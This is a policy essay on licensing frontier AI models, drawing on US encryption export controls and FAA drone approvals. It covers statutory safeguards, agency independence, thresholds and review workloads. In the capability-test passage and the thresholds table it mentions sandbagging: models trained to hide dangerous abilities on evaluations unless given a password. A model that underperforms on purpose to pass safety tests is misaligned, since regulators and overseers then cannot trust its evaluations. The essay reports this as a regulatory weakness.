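> 2. The Administrator may refuse a licence only if the required tests show that the model would substantially help a person without specialist training to make a weapon capable of killing more than 1,000 people. The Administrator may not consider the opinions the model expresses.
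> 3. The Administrator must decide within 45 days of receiving the test results. If the Administrator misses this deadline, the developer may ask the district court to order a decision within 7 days.
> 4. An Administrator who refuses a licence must give the developer written reasons and, within 5 days, ask the district court to confirm the refusal. The Administrator must prove that paragraph 2 applies. The refusal ends after 30 days unless the court confirms it or, for good cause, extends the period once by up to 30 days.
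> 5. Nobody needs a licence under this Act to publish source code or research.

The first paragraph addresses authority by naming the power, covering models that people use as a service, and expressly leaving the threshold to the agency. The rest deals mainly with speech. The repaired clause covers only one danger, and Congress would have to add others, such as cyberattacks, with equally specific wording. A court would also have to judge technical and perhaps secret evidence within weeks, so the statute should let judges see classified test results and appoint their own experts.

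The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had almost none of these safeguards, and export control law bars most ordinary court review of the department's decisions, much as it did when Bernstein sued. The letter would be very hard to defend if a court held that Fable's outputs were speech. If the court held otherwise, the safeguards would be optional, though most would still help a company waiting for an answer.

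### An agency whose leaders the president can fire

Supporters of licensing might want an independent agency, so that a new president could not change its decisions by replacing its leaders. From 1935, Congress could protect the members of many commissions from being fired by the president without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission on 29 June 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, at will.

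According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who use it must answer to him. In the majority's view, that power includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases inside the agency and suing companies. The Court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission and left open what protection lower-ranking officials can have. But a commission that licensed AI models would do most of the same things, so the president could almost certainly fire its members too.

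On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The case was also at an early stage, since the government had asked to remove Cook while her lawsuit continued, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. A new AI agency could not claim the Federal Reserve's history on either reading.

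Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. It could require a quorum (a minimum number of members who must take part) or votes from both parties. But these rules can backfire. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump fired one of its members, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. If an AI licensing agency lost its quorum, every new model would be either blocked or allowed, depending on the statute's default. A president could cause this by firing one or two members. The statute should name a senior official who can decide applications when the commission cannot. Any special majority should be calculated from all seats, including empty ones. Otherwise, the president could meet the requirement by firing the members who disagreed.

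Specific grounds for refusal, deadlines and court review would bind whoever ran the agency, but they mostly protect applicants. A company can sue if a hostile Administrator refuses its model, but anyone who wants to challenge a lenient one for approving a dangerous model would find it much harder to establish standing. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's decisions to relax its conditions on an abortion drug, because the doctors who sued had not shown that those decisions injured them. Congress could partly make up for this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each approval, along with any test results that would not help an attacker.

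## Deciding what needs a licence: encryption exports and AI thresholds

Even when a statute clearly authorises licensing, somebody has to decide which products need a licence. Companies like a threshold they can measure, but advances in technology can make it obsolete within a few years. This happened to American encryption controls, which depended largely on a single number for most of the 1990s.

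Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. An attacker who finds no flaw in the method has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The US government wanted foreigners to have keys short enough for American intelligence agencies to find.

### From munitions to a 40-bit limit

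During the Cold War, the State Department licensed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this suited weapons better than software, because approval took weeks or months and a company that sold through resellers often didn't know who its customers were. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the munitions law also did not require officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad.

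The rules covered only exports, but they weakened encryption inside the United States too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold everyone the weaker one. Diffie and Landau believe the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The limit probably satisfied neither side. A personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, which was poor protection for a company's business plans. But an intelligence agency has to decide in a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message is worth recording, and even weak encryption would make that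 harder if enough people used it.

### Clipper and key recovery

In 1993 the Clinton administration offered stronger encryption in return for government access. Its Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used 80-bit keys. Federal agencies would keep copies of the keys and release them under a court order. Few people wanted the chip, and in 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys instead, and renamed the idea "key recovery".

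That October, Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later products. Licences would last six months at a time, and companies that made no progress could lose theirs. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop the technology, and more than forty others later joined. But not every member fully supported key recovery. In September 1997 RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote that it was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives".

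In November 1996 President Clinton moved export control of most non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. But he also gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy and exempted encryption from the foreign availability provisions that normally applied to Commerce's controls. The State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too.

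In September 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition and let companies export 56-bit products to most of the world after a single review. By then, 56-bit encryption no longer offered much protection.

### How the threshold decayed

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, entered a code-breaking contest with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours.

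The group was a little lucky, because the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and on average a search finds the right one halfway through. The average time is therefore 2^(*n*−1) divided by the number of keys the machine tests each second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 88 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
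| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^19 years, or over 4 billion times the age of the universe |

*The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives a similar average of 4.5 days to find a 56-bit key. Six months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) and a worldwide team of volunteers found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours.

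Cryptographers had predicted this. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated that $10,000 worth of ordinary programmable chips could find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes and a 56-bit key in a year and a half. With $300,000 worth of custom chips, they expected to find a 56-bit key in three hours. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired them, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). Their three-hour estimate exaggerated the danger, since the real machine cost slightly less but was nearly 40 times slower. The error made little difference to the policy, because if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as they assumed, the same money buys a machine 40 times faster after about eight years.

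On the same assumption, a key loses the equivalent of one bit of protection every 18 months. The government could have compensated by raising the limit by two bits every three years, but any limit low enough for the intelligence agencies would still have been too low for customers such as banks. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computation than with a 40-bit key, so customers had no reason to accept a weaker one.

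### Foreign products

By the late 1990s, foreign customers could buy strong encryption from suppliers outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES. Britain made the most products (139), followed by Germany (104).

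The researchers started from an existing database, posted requests for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, and searched trade magazines and the web. They counted products, not sales, so an obscure program counted as much as a bestseller. Some of the increase may have come from better searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

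A government advisory committee found stronger evidence that American companies were losing business because of the controls. In 1998 it described Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and it later won half the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of banking software because of a restriction on one of its components.

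### The rule of January 2000 and what remains

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere after a technical review. If the bureau did not object within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the company could go ahead. Companies could also sell widely sold "retail" products to foreign governments, but they needed a licence to sell them other products. Anyone could publish source code online without a review, as long as they told the bureau where to find it or sent a copy.

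Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise. American intelligence mainly targets national communications systems, and the equipment that protects those systems did not count as retail. The new rule therefore let companies sell to ordinary customers while the government kept control over the exports that mattered most to the NSA.

The review requirement has shrunk further since then. Later in 2000, after the European Union freed its own encryption trade, Commerce generally dropped the 30-day wait for exports to 23 countries, including the EU's members. In *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration) replaced the wait for less sensitive products with a registration and an annual report in which companies classified their own products. It later abolished the registration too.

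Today's rule is called License Exception ENC. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, exporters can classify most ordinary products themselves, and some must report them once a year. A company still has to submit a request, and for many destinations wait 30 days, before it exports items such as:

- high-capacity network equipment
- tools for breaking encryption or penetrating networks
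- encryption made to a customer's specification or for governments
- quantum cryptography
- encryption methods that do not follow published standards
- chips and software libraries that other companies build into their products, unless they qualify as mass-market goods

A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the requests. A request still counts as approved after 30 days without a reply, although the bureau can pause the count while it asks for more information. Companies must also report many sales of the most sensitive items twice a year. This much smaller requirement has survived five changes of president since 2000, so the encryption rule has been softened but has also lasted.

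### Why the government gave way

The industry's best argument against the controls was the spread of foreign products, but the government had some grounds to doubt it. A 1996 joint study by Commerce and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than advertised. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, later said that hardly anyone examined the industry's claim that foreigners would refuse products with key escrow, the Clipper arrangement, because "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies."

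Baker was one of 11 former officials, business leaders, campaigners and experts whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Most thought industry pressure was the main reason the government abandoned key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's encryption committee, recalled officials asking by late 1997 why they were still holding back American industry. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and only about a fifth of the people they approached agreed to take part. Because the interviews were about key escrow, they are only indirect evidence about the January 2000 rule.

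Accounts differ on how much the lawsuits affected the policy. McConnell said that briefings for senior officials never mentioned the speech cases as relevant, but Richard George, an NSA technical director, thought the rulings were the main cause. Neither recollection settles whether the appeals ruling of May 1999 influenced the rule that followed eight months later. The ruling probably influenced part of the rule, because Commerce exempted published source code, the subject of the lawsuits, from review. But Commerce also had a practical reason for the exemption, since volunteers in many countries were writing software together, often with no single company that could apply for a licence.

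The industry also lobbied effectively. Microsoft worked through trade associations and supported civil liberties groups, and New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a coordinated campaign that included privacy advocates and technical experts. In 1999 five House committees approved versions of a bill on encryption exports, although the Congressional Research Service notes that two of them were much more restrictive. Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced the new policy that September. By changing the regulation, the administration avoided a statute that would have limited its power to tighten the rules again.

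Some officials had also stopped believing that the controls worked. William Reinsch, who ran them at Commerce, reasoned that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, they should buy American products rather than ones the government knew nothing about. The armed forces wanted to buy secure commercial software, which the export rules discouraged companies from making. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a long-running NSA effort to break or secretly weaken commercial encryption, and Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in this after losing the public argument.

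Industry pressure is the best single explanation for the reversal of encryption export controls, but companies had been complaining since at least 1993 without success. Their case was stronger by 1999 because the internet had made the lost sales much larger, and hundreds of foreign products had reduced the controls' benefit to national security.

### Four thresholds for AI

AI has no measure as simple as key length. Biden's executive order and the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights both set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires approval before release, but a licensing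 law could use the same thresholds.

Other options are to test what a model can do, or to use a secret test, as the June 2026 order does for cyber abilities.

| Threshold | What it misses | How developers can avoid it | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient models, and computing power that a model uses while answering | Train a small model on a larger one's answers | The European Commission in the EU; the legislature in California, with advice from a state department |
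| Revenue | Rich laboratories with few sales | Put the model in a separate company, if the law does not count affiliates | Usually the legislature |
| Capability tests | Dangers that nobody tests for | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | Whoever the law puts in charge of the tests |
| Classified cyber benchmark | Biological and other non-cyber dangers | Decline to take part, while the scheme is voluntary | Federal agencies, in secret |

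Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the model behind its R1 system with about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several difficult mathematics and programming tests.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026. Cheaper chips also let more companies train models above the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more ordinary models over time while missing more dangerous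 ones. Raising it would exempt some of the ordinary models but miss even more of the dangerous ones, so regular updates alone will not solve both problems. The EU deals with this partly by letting the Commission add models below the threshold and letting developers argue that a model above it is not dangerous.

A revenue threshold is useful for sparing small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised $1 billion in 2024 without having a product. A revenue threshold would exempt such a company until it had sales, and by then it might already have released a dangerous model.

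Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but the results depend on how hard the testers try. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that developers could train a model to hide dangerous knowledge unless the user entered a password. A developer also has to run the tests before it knows whether it needs a licence. Regulators could use a low compute threshold to decide who must be tested, and the test results to decide who needs a licence. A small, efficient model could still fall below the threshold, so officials would need the power to order tests there too.

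Outsiders cannot tell whether a classified benchmark is out of date, whereas anyone who could do the arithmetic could show that 56-bit encryption keys were too short. The June order's benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a licensing scheme would need other tests for biological weapons.

A threshold could also move automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislatures would not have to update that definition, but somebody would have to measure the best models, including unreleased ones. The definition would also stop covering a dangerous model once it fell more than a year behind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for Britain that would work from broad principles. It could keep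 supervising an older model that was still dangerous, but companies would find its decisions harder to predict.

### How long a licence can keep a capability off the market

For AI, foreign availability mostly means open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

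Suppose an American agency refuses to license a closed model in January because it is too good at cyberattacks. By Epoch AI's estimate, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by July or August. If Raschka's general estimate held for cybersecurity, they could do so by April. After that, the refusal would mainly stop an American company from selling something a foreign one gives away. Even a 45-day review would take up about half of a three-month lead, or nearly a quarter of a lead of six to seven months.

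These estimates are rough, and refusing a licence might itself lengthen the lag, because open-weight developers can train on a closed model's answers only if that model is released. They may also tune their models to do well on public tests, which would make the real gap larger than it looks. But an open-weight model that is behind on average may already be ahead at the particular task that worries officials.

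The government's interventions in June 2026 were well within these limits. Anthropic's Fable was offline for less than three weeks, and officials delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 12 days. Open-weight developers had little time to catch up, so neither case is evidence that an American agency could keep a capability off the market for a year.

### The value of delay

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. If defenders get a model before attackers do, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The benefit is smaller if users are slow to install the fixes. Delay also helps more against some dangers than others. Six months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but usually too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

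The scheme might still work even though each refusal would lose its effect, because a threshold that always covered the newest models could give defenders a head start with each generation. Officials would have to drop older models as equivalents became freely available. Otherwise, they would repeat the mistake of restricting American exports of strong encryption that foreign companies already sold.

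Encryption controls also slowed the spread of encryption. Even Diffie and Landau, who worked for a computer company and wanted looser rules, concluded that the policy had limited it for forty of its fifty years. But the delay left businesses and private citizens with weaker protection. An AI licence could do similar harm if it kept a useful security tool from defenders as well as attackers, so giving defenders early access matters as much as the delay itself.

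### How AI differs from encryption

An AI licence may be easier to enforce than the encryption rules were. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote PGP, an e-mail encryption program that spread around the world. The government investigated him for breaking the export rules but dropped the case in 1996. No individual could train a frontier model, because that takes a large data centre full of expensive chips. Officials can find such a data centre, and the United States already controls the export of the chips. However, once a developer has trained a model, copying the weights costs almost nothing.

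Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to supervise than encryption did. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption, while only a small number of developers anywhere can train a model close to the frontier. Having so few developers helps only if their governments cooperate, because a single developer that publishes its weights can supply everybody else. An American agency can license every developer in California without affecting Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi.

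The most useful difference from encryption software is that many people use AI models through the developer's own servers. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP from people's computers, but Anthropic cut off access to Fable within hours. A regulator can therefore approve a hosted model on moderately good evidence and withdraw it if problems appear. Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence before a developer releases them. The Diffusion Rule did the opposite by exempting published weights, much as Commerce had exempted published source code in 2000. Officials have tended to exempt published files because they are the hardest to control, both legally and practically.

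## Matching the review to the workload: drone approvals

Wherever a government sets its threshold, officials have to rule on the applications above it. When drones became cheap, the FAA received far more applications for commercial flights than its staff could process. It responded by allowing whole classes of flight under fixed conditions, and it has done the same several times since.

### The ban and the Pirker case

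In a 2007 policy notice, the FAA let hobbyists keep flying model aircraft under voluntary guidelines but required anyone flying a drone for business to get its approval. It approved almost nobody. In testimony to Congress, the agency's deputy head mentioned two models that it had certified in July 2013 for work in the Arctic (Whitaker 2015, *Drones*).

Raphael Pirker tested the ban on commercial drone flights in 2011, when he flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video. The FAA later proposed a $10,000 fine for reckless flying. An administrative judge dismissed the fine in March 2014. He found that the agency had always treated such machines as models, not "aircraft", and that a policy notice could not bind the public. In November the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in these cases, reversed his decision. It held that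 an aircraft is any device people use for flight, so the rule against reckless flying covered drones. Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault. The FAA could punish dangerous flying, but the board never decided whether the ban was binding.

### Exemptions under section 333

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to write general rules for drones by 30 September 2015. Until then, section 333 of the same law let the agency exempt low-risk drones from the airworthiness certificate that other aircraft need. The FAA announced in May 2014, two months after the judge's ruling, that it would consider petitions. It granted the first six exemptions to film companies that September.

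An operator petitioning the FAA had to list the regulations it wanted relief from and explain why its flights would be safe. *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA took as long as 215 days to answer. The operator then needed a separate certificate for each block of airspace, which could take another 60 days, according to General Aviation News (2015).

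In spring 2015 the FAA simplified both steps. It gave each successful petitioner a blanket certificate for flights up to 200 feet, away from airports. It also introduced "summary grants" for petitions that resembled ones it had already approved, and contractors checked those petitions against a template. Grants rose from 34 in March to 314 in May.

| Date | Petitions received so far | Exemptions granted so far | Grants per month | Wait |
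|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Hundreds | About 70 | 34 | Up to 215 days |
| August 2015 | More than 2,200 | More than 900 | About 350 | Within the FAA's 120-day goal |
| April 2016 | More than 15,000 | More than 4,600 | About 460 | Over the goal at some point in 2016 |

The FAA was mostly approving similar requests. *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016) examined all 2,732 exemptions from the programme's first 15 months. About three-quarters covered photography, film or real estate, and one manufacturer, DJI, made two-thirds of the listed drones. Many petitioners who offered a range of services seemed to have copied their descriptions from earlier petitions.

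The FAA also learned little about applicants from its review. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA relied on what petitioners wrote and did not check, before or after approval, whether they could meet the conditions of their exemptions. One operator flew a drone a mile from a major airport and explained that he had not read and understood his exemption. The FAA often did not know where operators were based, because many petitions gave only a lawyer's address.

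### The queue arithmetic

Two formulas describe a licensing office's workload:

> backlog at the end of a month = backlog at the start + applications received − applications decided
>
> wait for a new applicant, in months ≈ backlog ÷ applications decided per month

The second formula assumes that officials take applications in order and keep up a steady pace.

By August 2015, the FAA had received about 2,200 petitions and granted 900, according to Roll Call's *FAA Exemptions Prove American Industries Want to Fly UAS* (2015), a commentary by a drone trade group. That left at most 1,300 waiting. A new petitioner could expect to wait 3.7 months at a rate of about 350 grants a month. This is a little under 120 days, which fits the auditors' finding that the FAA was meeting its goal.

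Eight months later, the FAA had received a total of 15,000 petitions and granted 4,600, according to General Aviation News (2016). Over those months it had received about 1,600 petitions a month and granted about 460, so the backlog had grown by up to 1,140 a month, to as many as 10,400. At 460 decisions a month, a backlog of that size would take almost two years to clear.

This is an upper limit, because the totals leave out petitions that the FAA refused or the petitioners withdrew. Gettinger and Holland Michel put the backlog in March 2016 at "several thousand". If the backlog was 5,000 petitions, the wait was still about 11 months.

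The FAA was granting exemptions more than ten times as fast as in March 2015, but it would have had to work about three and a half times faster still to stop the backlog growing. Speeding up probably attracted some of the new petitions, since a business that would not wait seven months for permission might wait four. An agency that bases its staffing on the number of applications it receives under a slow process will therefore hire too few people for a fast one.

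### Part 107

The FAA's general rule, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, 11 months after Congress's deadline. A commercial operator no longer needed an exemption if the drone weighed less than 55 pounds and the flight stayed within fixed limits. The pilot had to keep the drone in sight, below 400 feet and under 100 miles an hour, fly in daylight or twilight, avoid passing over bystanders and give way to other aircraft.

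According to JD Supra (2016), these limits largely followed the conditions that the FAA had already been attaching to exemptions. The agency had in effect already written its general rule and was applying it through individual exemption letters.

The main change was that the FAA now checked the pilot's knowledge instead of the business's plans, though it still required approval in advance. Exemption holders had needed a licence to fly ordinary aircraft, which costs thousands of dollars and involves no training in handling a drone. Part 107 replaced it with a certificate for drone pilots, who have to pass a multiple-choice test on airspace, weather and the rules.

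A test centre can mark thousands of these tests without an official reading them. More than 400,000 people held the certificate by 2025. At 460 decisions a month, the FAA would have needed over 70 years to approve that many petitions.

The rule also dealt with the backlog. In *I applied for a Section 333 exemption*, the FAA tells petitioners that it will close any petition for a flight that Part 107 allows. The FAA had granted 5,541 exemptions under section 333 by the time Congress replaced that section in 2018. Drones of 55 pounds or more still need individual exemptions under the replacement section.

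### Waivers and automatic airspace approval

Part 107 left out some of the flights businesses wanted most, including flights at night, over people and beyond the pilot's sight. An operator could apply for a waiver for these by showing that its flight would be just as safe.

Waivers soon caused similar problems. *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), a later audit by the same watchdog, found that the FAA had refused 73 percent of requests to waive its operating limits and often explained its refusals badly. Applicants were partly to blame, since many applications were no more than two sentences long, according to the FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis*. But people write poor applications when they don't know what the agency wants, and reviewing them takes time that officials could spend on good ones.

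Officials still spent a lot of that time on refusals in 2024. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, the head of the drone trade association AUVSI counted 809 waivers that year and estimated that the FAA approved 19 percent of requests. If that estimate is right, officials handled over 4,000 applications to grant those waivers. AUVSI wants a general rule to replace many of them, so it has an interest in making the process look wasteful.

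The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) ended the waiver requirement for night flights and some flights over people. Most of the waivers the agency had granted until then were for night flying. A pilot can now fly at night with updated training and a light that others can see from three miles away. For flights over people, the conditions depend on the drone's weight and how badly it could injure someone. The FAA had seen which conditions it kept imposing in waivers, and the new rule applied them to everyone.

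Part 107 pilots also needed permission for each flight in controlled airspace, which surrounds most busy airports. At first, FAA staff reviewed these requests by hand, and the agency told pilots to allow up to 90 days. In late 2017, it began testing the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), which usually processes requests within seconds.

LAANC is fast because officials decide in advance how high a drone can safely fly near each airport. They divide the surrounding airspace into squares and set a height limit for each one, so they make one decision per square instead of one per flight. A pilot enters the place, time and height in an app, and the software approves the flight if it stays below the square's limit and no temporary restriction applies. A person reviews requests to fly higher. By August 2018 LAANC had processed more than 22,000 requests.

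### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Flights beyond the pilot's sight are harder to approve as a class because the pilot cannot look out for other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their position, and a drone can carry a receiver for these signals. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to broadcast. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for these flights by December 2025, and that most relied on such receivers.

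The FAA has sped up one type of waiver, for police and fire departments that use drones to reach emergencies before their officers do. Until April 2025, each department had to make its own safety case, which often took 11 months or more, according to a 2025 Police1 article by the head of a public safety drone group. Departments can now fill in a checklist instead. About 87 percent of applicants choose the simpler version, under which they fly below 200 feet or close to buildings, where other aircraft are rare. The rest can fly up to 400 feet if they have equipment to detect other aircraft. But the FAA still reviews each application individually if one pilot wants to control several drones at once, according to DroneXL (2026).

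In the first eight weeks of this process, through 11 June 2025, the FAA received 300 applications and approved 214, or almost four a day. Of the 78 still pending, 58 were waiting for the departments to correct or complete them. The queue arithmetic, dividing the other 20 by the daily rate, gives a wait of about five days, close to the one-week average that Police1 reports.

Demand for these waivers rose too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, citing an FAA representative, counts 976 waivers from 2018 to April 2025, and more than 1,000 departments with new ones in the next ten months. Police1 puts the earlier figure at just over 50. The two sources probably count different things, but both describe a sharp increase.

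The foundation's main concern is surveillance. The FAA examines whether a police drone might hit an aircraft, not whether it films people in their gardens. The slow approval process also limited surveillance, though nobody had designed it to. Before speeding up a review, a government should find out whether the delay has been preventing some other harm, and who will deal with that harm afterwards.

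A general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, Part 108, has taken much longer. The FAA published a proposal in August 2025, nearly 11 months after Congress's deadline. It would require a fairly simple permit for lower-risk flights, and a certificate and closer supervision for larger or riskier operations. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met agreed technical standards.

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA also missed the 7 December 2026 deadline for the final version. The White House office that reviews regulations received the text on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 8 December.

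The most contentious part of the proposal is the right-of-way rule. Drones must currently avoid all other aircraft. Under the proposal, an aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, though not near airports, in busy airspace or over the most crowded areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect every aircraft, whether it broadcasts or not.

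A waiver mostly imposes duties on the company that asked for it. Part 108 would also impose a duty on people who didn't ask for one, such as the pilot of an old crop duster. General rules can therefore create opponents that individual approvals do not, which may be one reason the rules take so long. Part 107 was also slow, taking effect more than seven years after an advisory committee recommended a rule for small drones in April 2009.

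The FAA also has less evidence about flights beyond the pilot's sight than their number suggests. Operators made more than 40,000 of these flights in one of its trial programmes, but according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, fewer than 763, or under 2 percent, took place without an observer watching the sky. The trial therefore gave little information about flights without observers, which companies most want to make because an observer on every route would make deliveries too expensive.

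### Did the FAA give up too much?

Part 107 may have been a retreat under industry pressure, or a sensible decision to stop reviewing flights that did not need review. The available safety data fit the second explanation better, but the data are poor.

Pilots and others reported more than 1,100 drone sightings to the FAA in 2015, up from 238 in 2014. The DOT Office of Inspector General analysed 1,411 reports from late 2014 to early 2016. In 71 percent, the drone was at or above 400 feet, and in 4 percent, a pilot took evasive action or declared a near miss. The FAA had not verified any of these reports, and a worried pilot can mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone.

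This increase came before Part 107, while commercial operators still needed individual approval. Many of the drones probably belonged to hobbyists or to businesses that had never applied, so reviewing petitions more carefully would not have stopped them. In later years the FAA still reported more than 100 sightings a month, about the same as in March 2016, although there were far more drones. That is mildly reassuring, but pilots may have got used to drones and stopped reporting them.

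Two well-known collisions also involved hobbyists. In 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near New York, and in January 2025 another damaged a plane that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Both operators had lost sight of their drones in restricted airspace. Neither section 333 nor Part 107 permitted such flights.

Enforcement was weak before and after the change. By April 2016, the FAA had started 30 enforcement actions against drone operators, collected $22,805 in penalties and sent at least 625 letters explaining the rules. It had also taken four months to act on monthly reports from an exemption holder who was flying at night, against the exemption's conditions. The 2018 audit found that the FAA had still inspected few operators.

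For small drones within the pilot's sight, the change was probably right. The FAA dropped a review that mostly checked paperwork and added a test of whether pilots knew the rules. But a general rule depends on people staying within its limits, so officials who no longer read petitions should spend some of that time on inspections. The FAA was slow to do this. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), published ten years after Part 107, still lists a specialised team of drone inspectors as a goal. The report also describes using AI to process waivers faster, which would shorten the queue without a general rule.

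### When to approve a class

The FAA's experience suggests that a busy licensing office should review the first cases individually and record the conditions it imposes. If it keeps imposing the same conditions, it can turn them into a general rule and individually review only the cases the rule doesn't cover.

This works badly when there are too few cases for officials to tell which conditions matter, or when one mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose one applicant in 100 is dangerous, a dangerous applicant has a one-in-100 chance of causing an accident, and a review would always prevent it. If the accident would cost $100,000, each review prevents $10 of expected harm and is not worth doing. If it would cost $10 billion, each review prevents $1 million of expected harm, which would pay for a lot of testing. A faulty general rule is also worse than a faulty individual approval, because it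 lets through every product with the same flaw.

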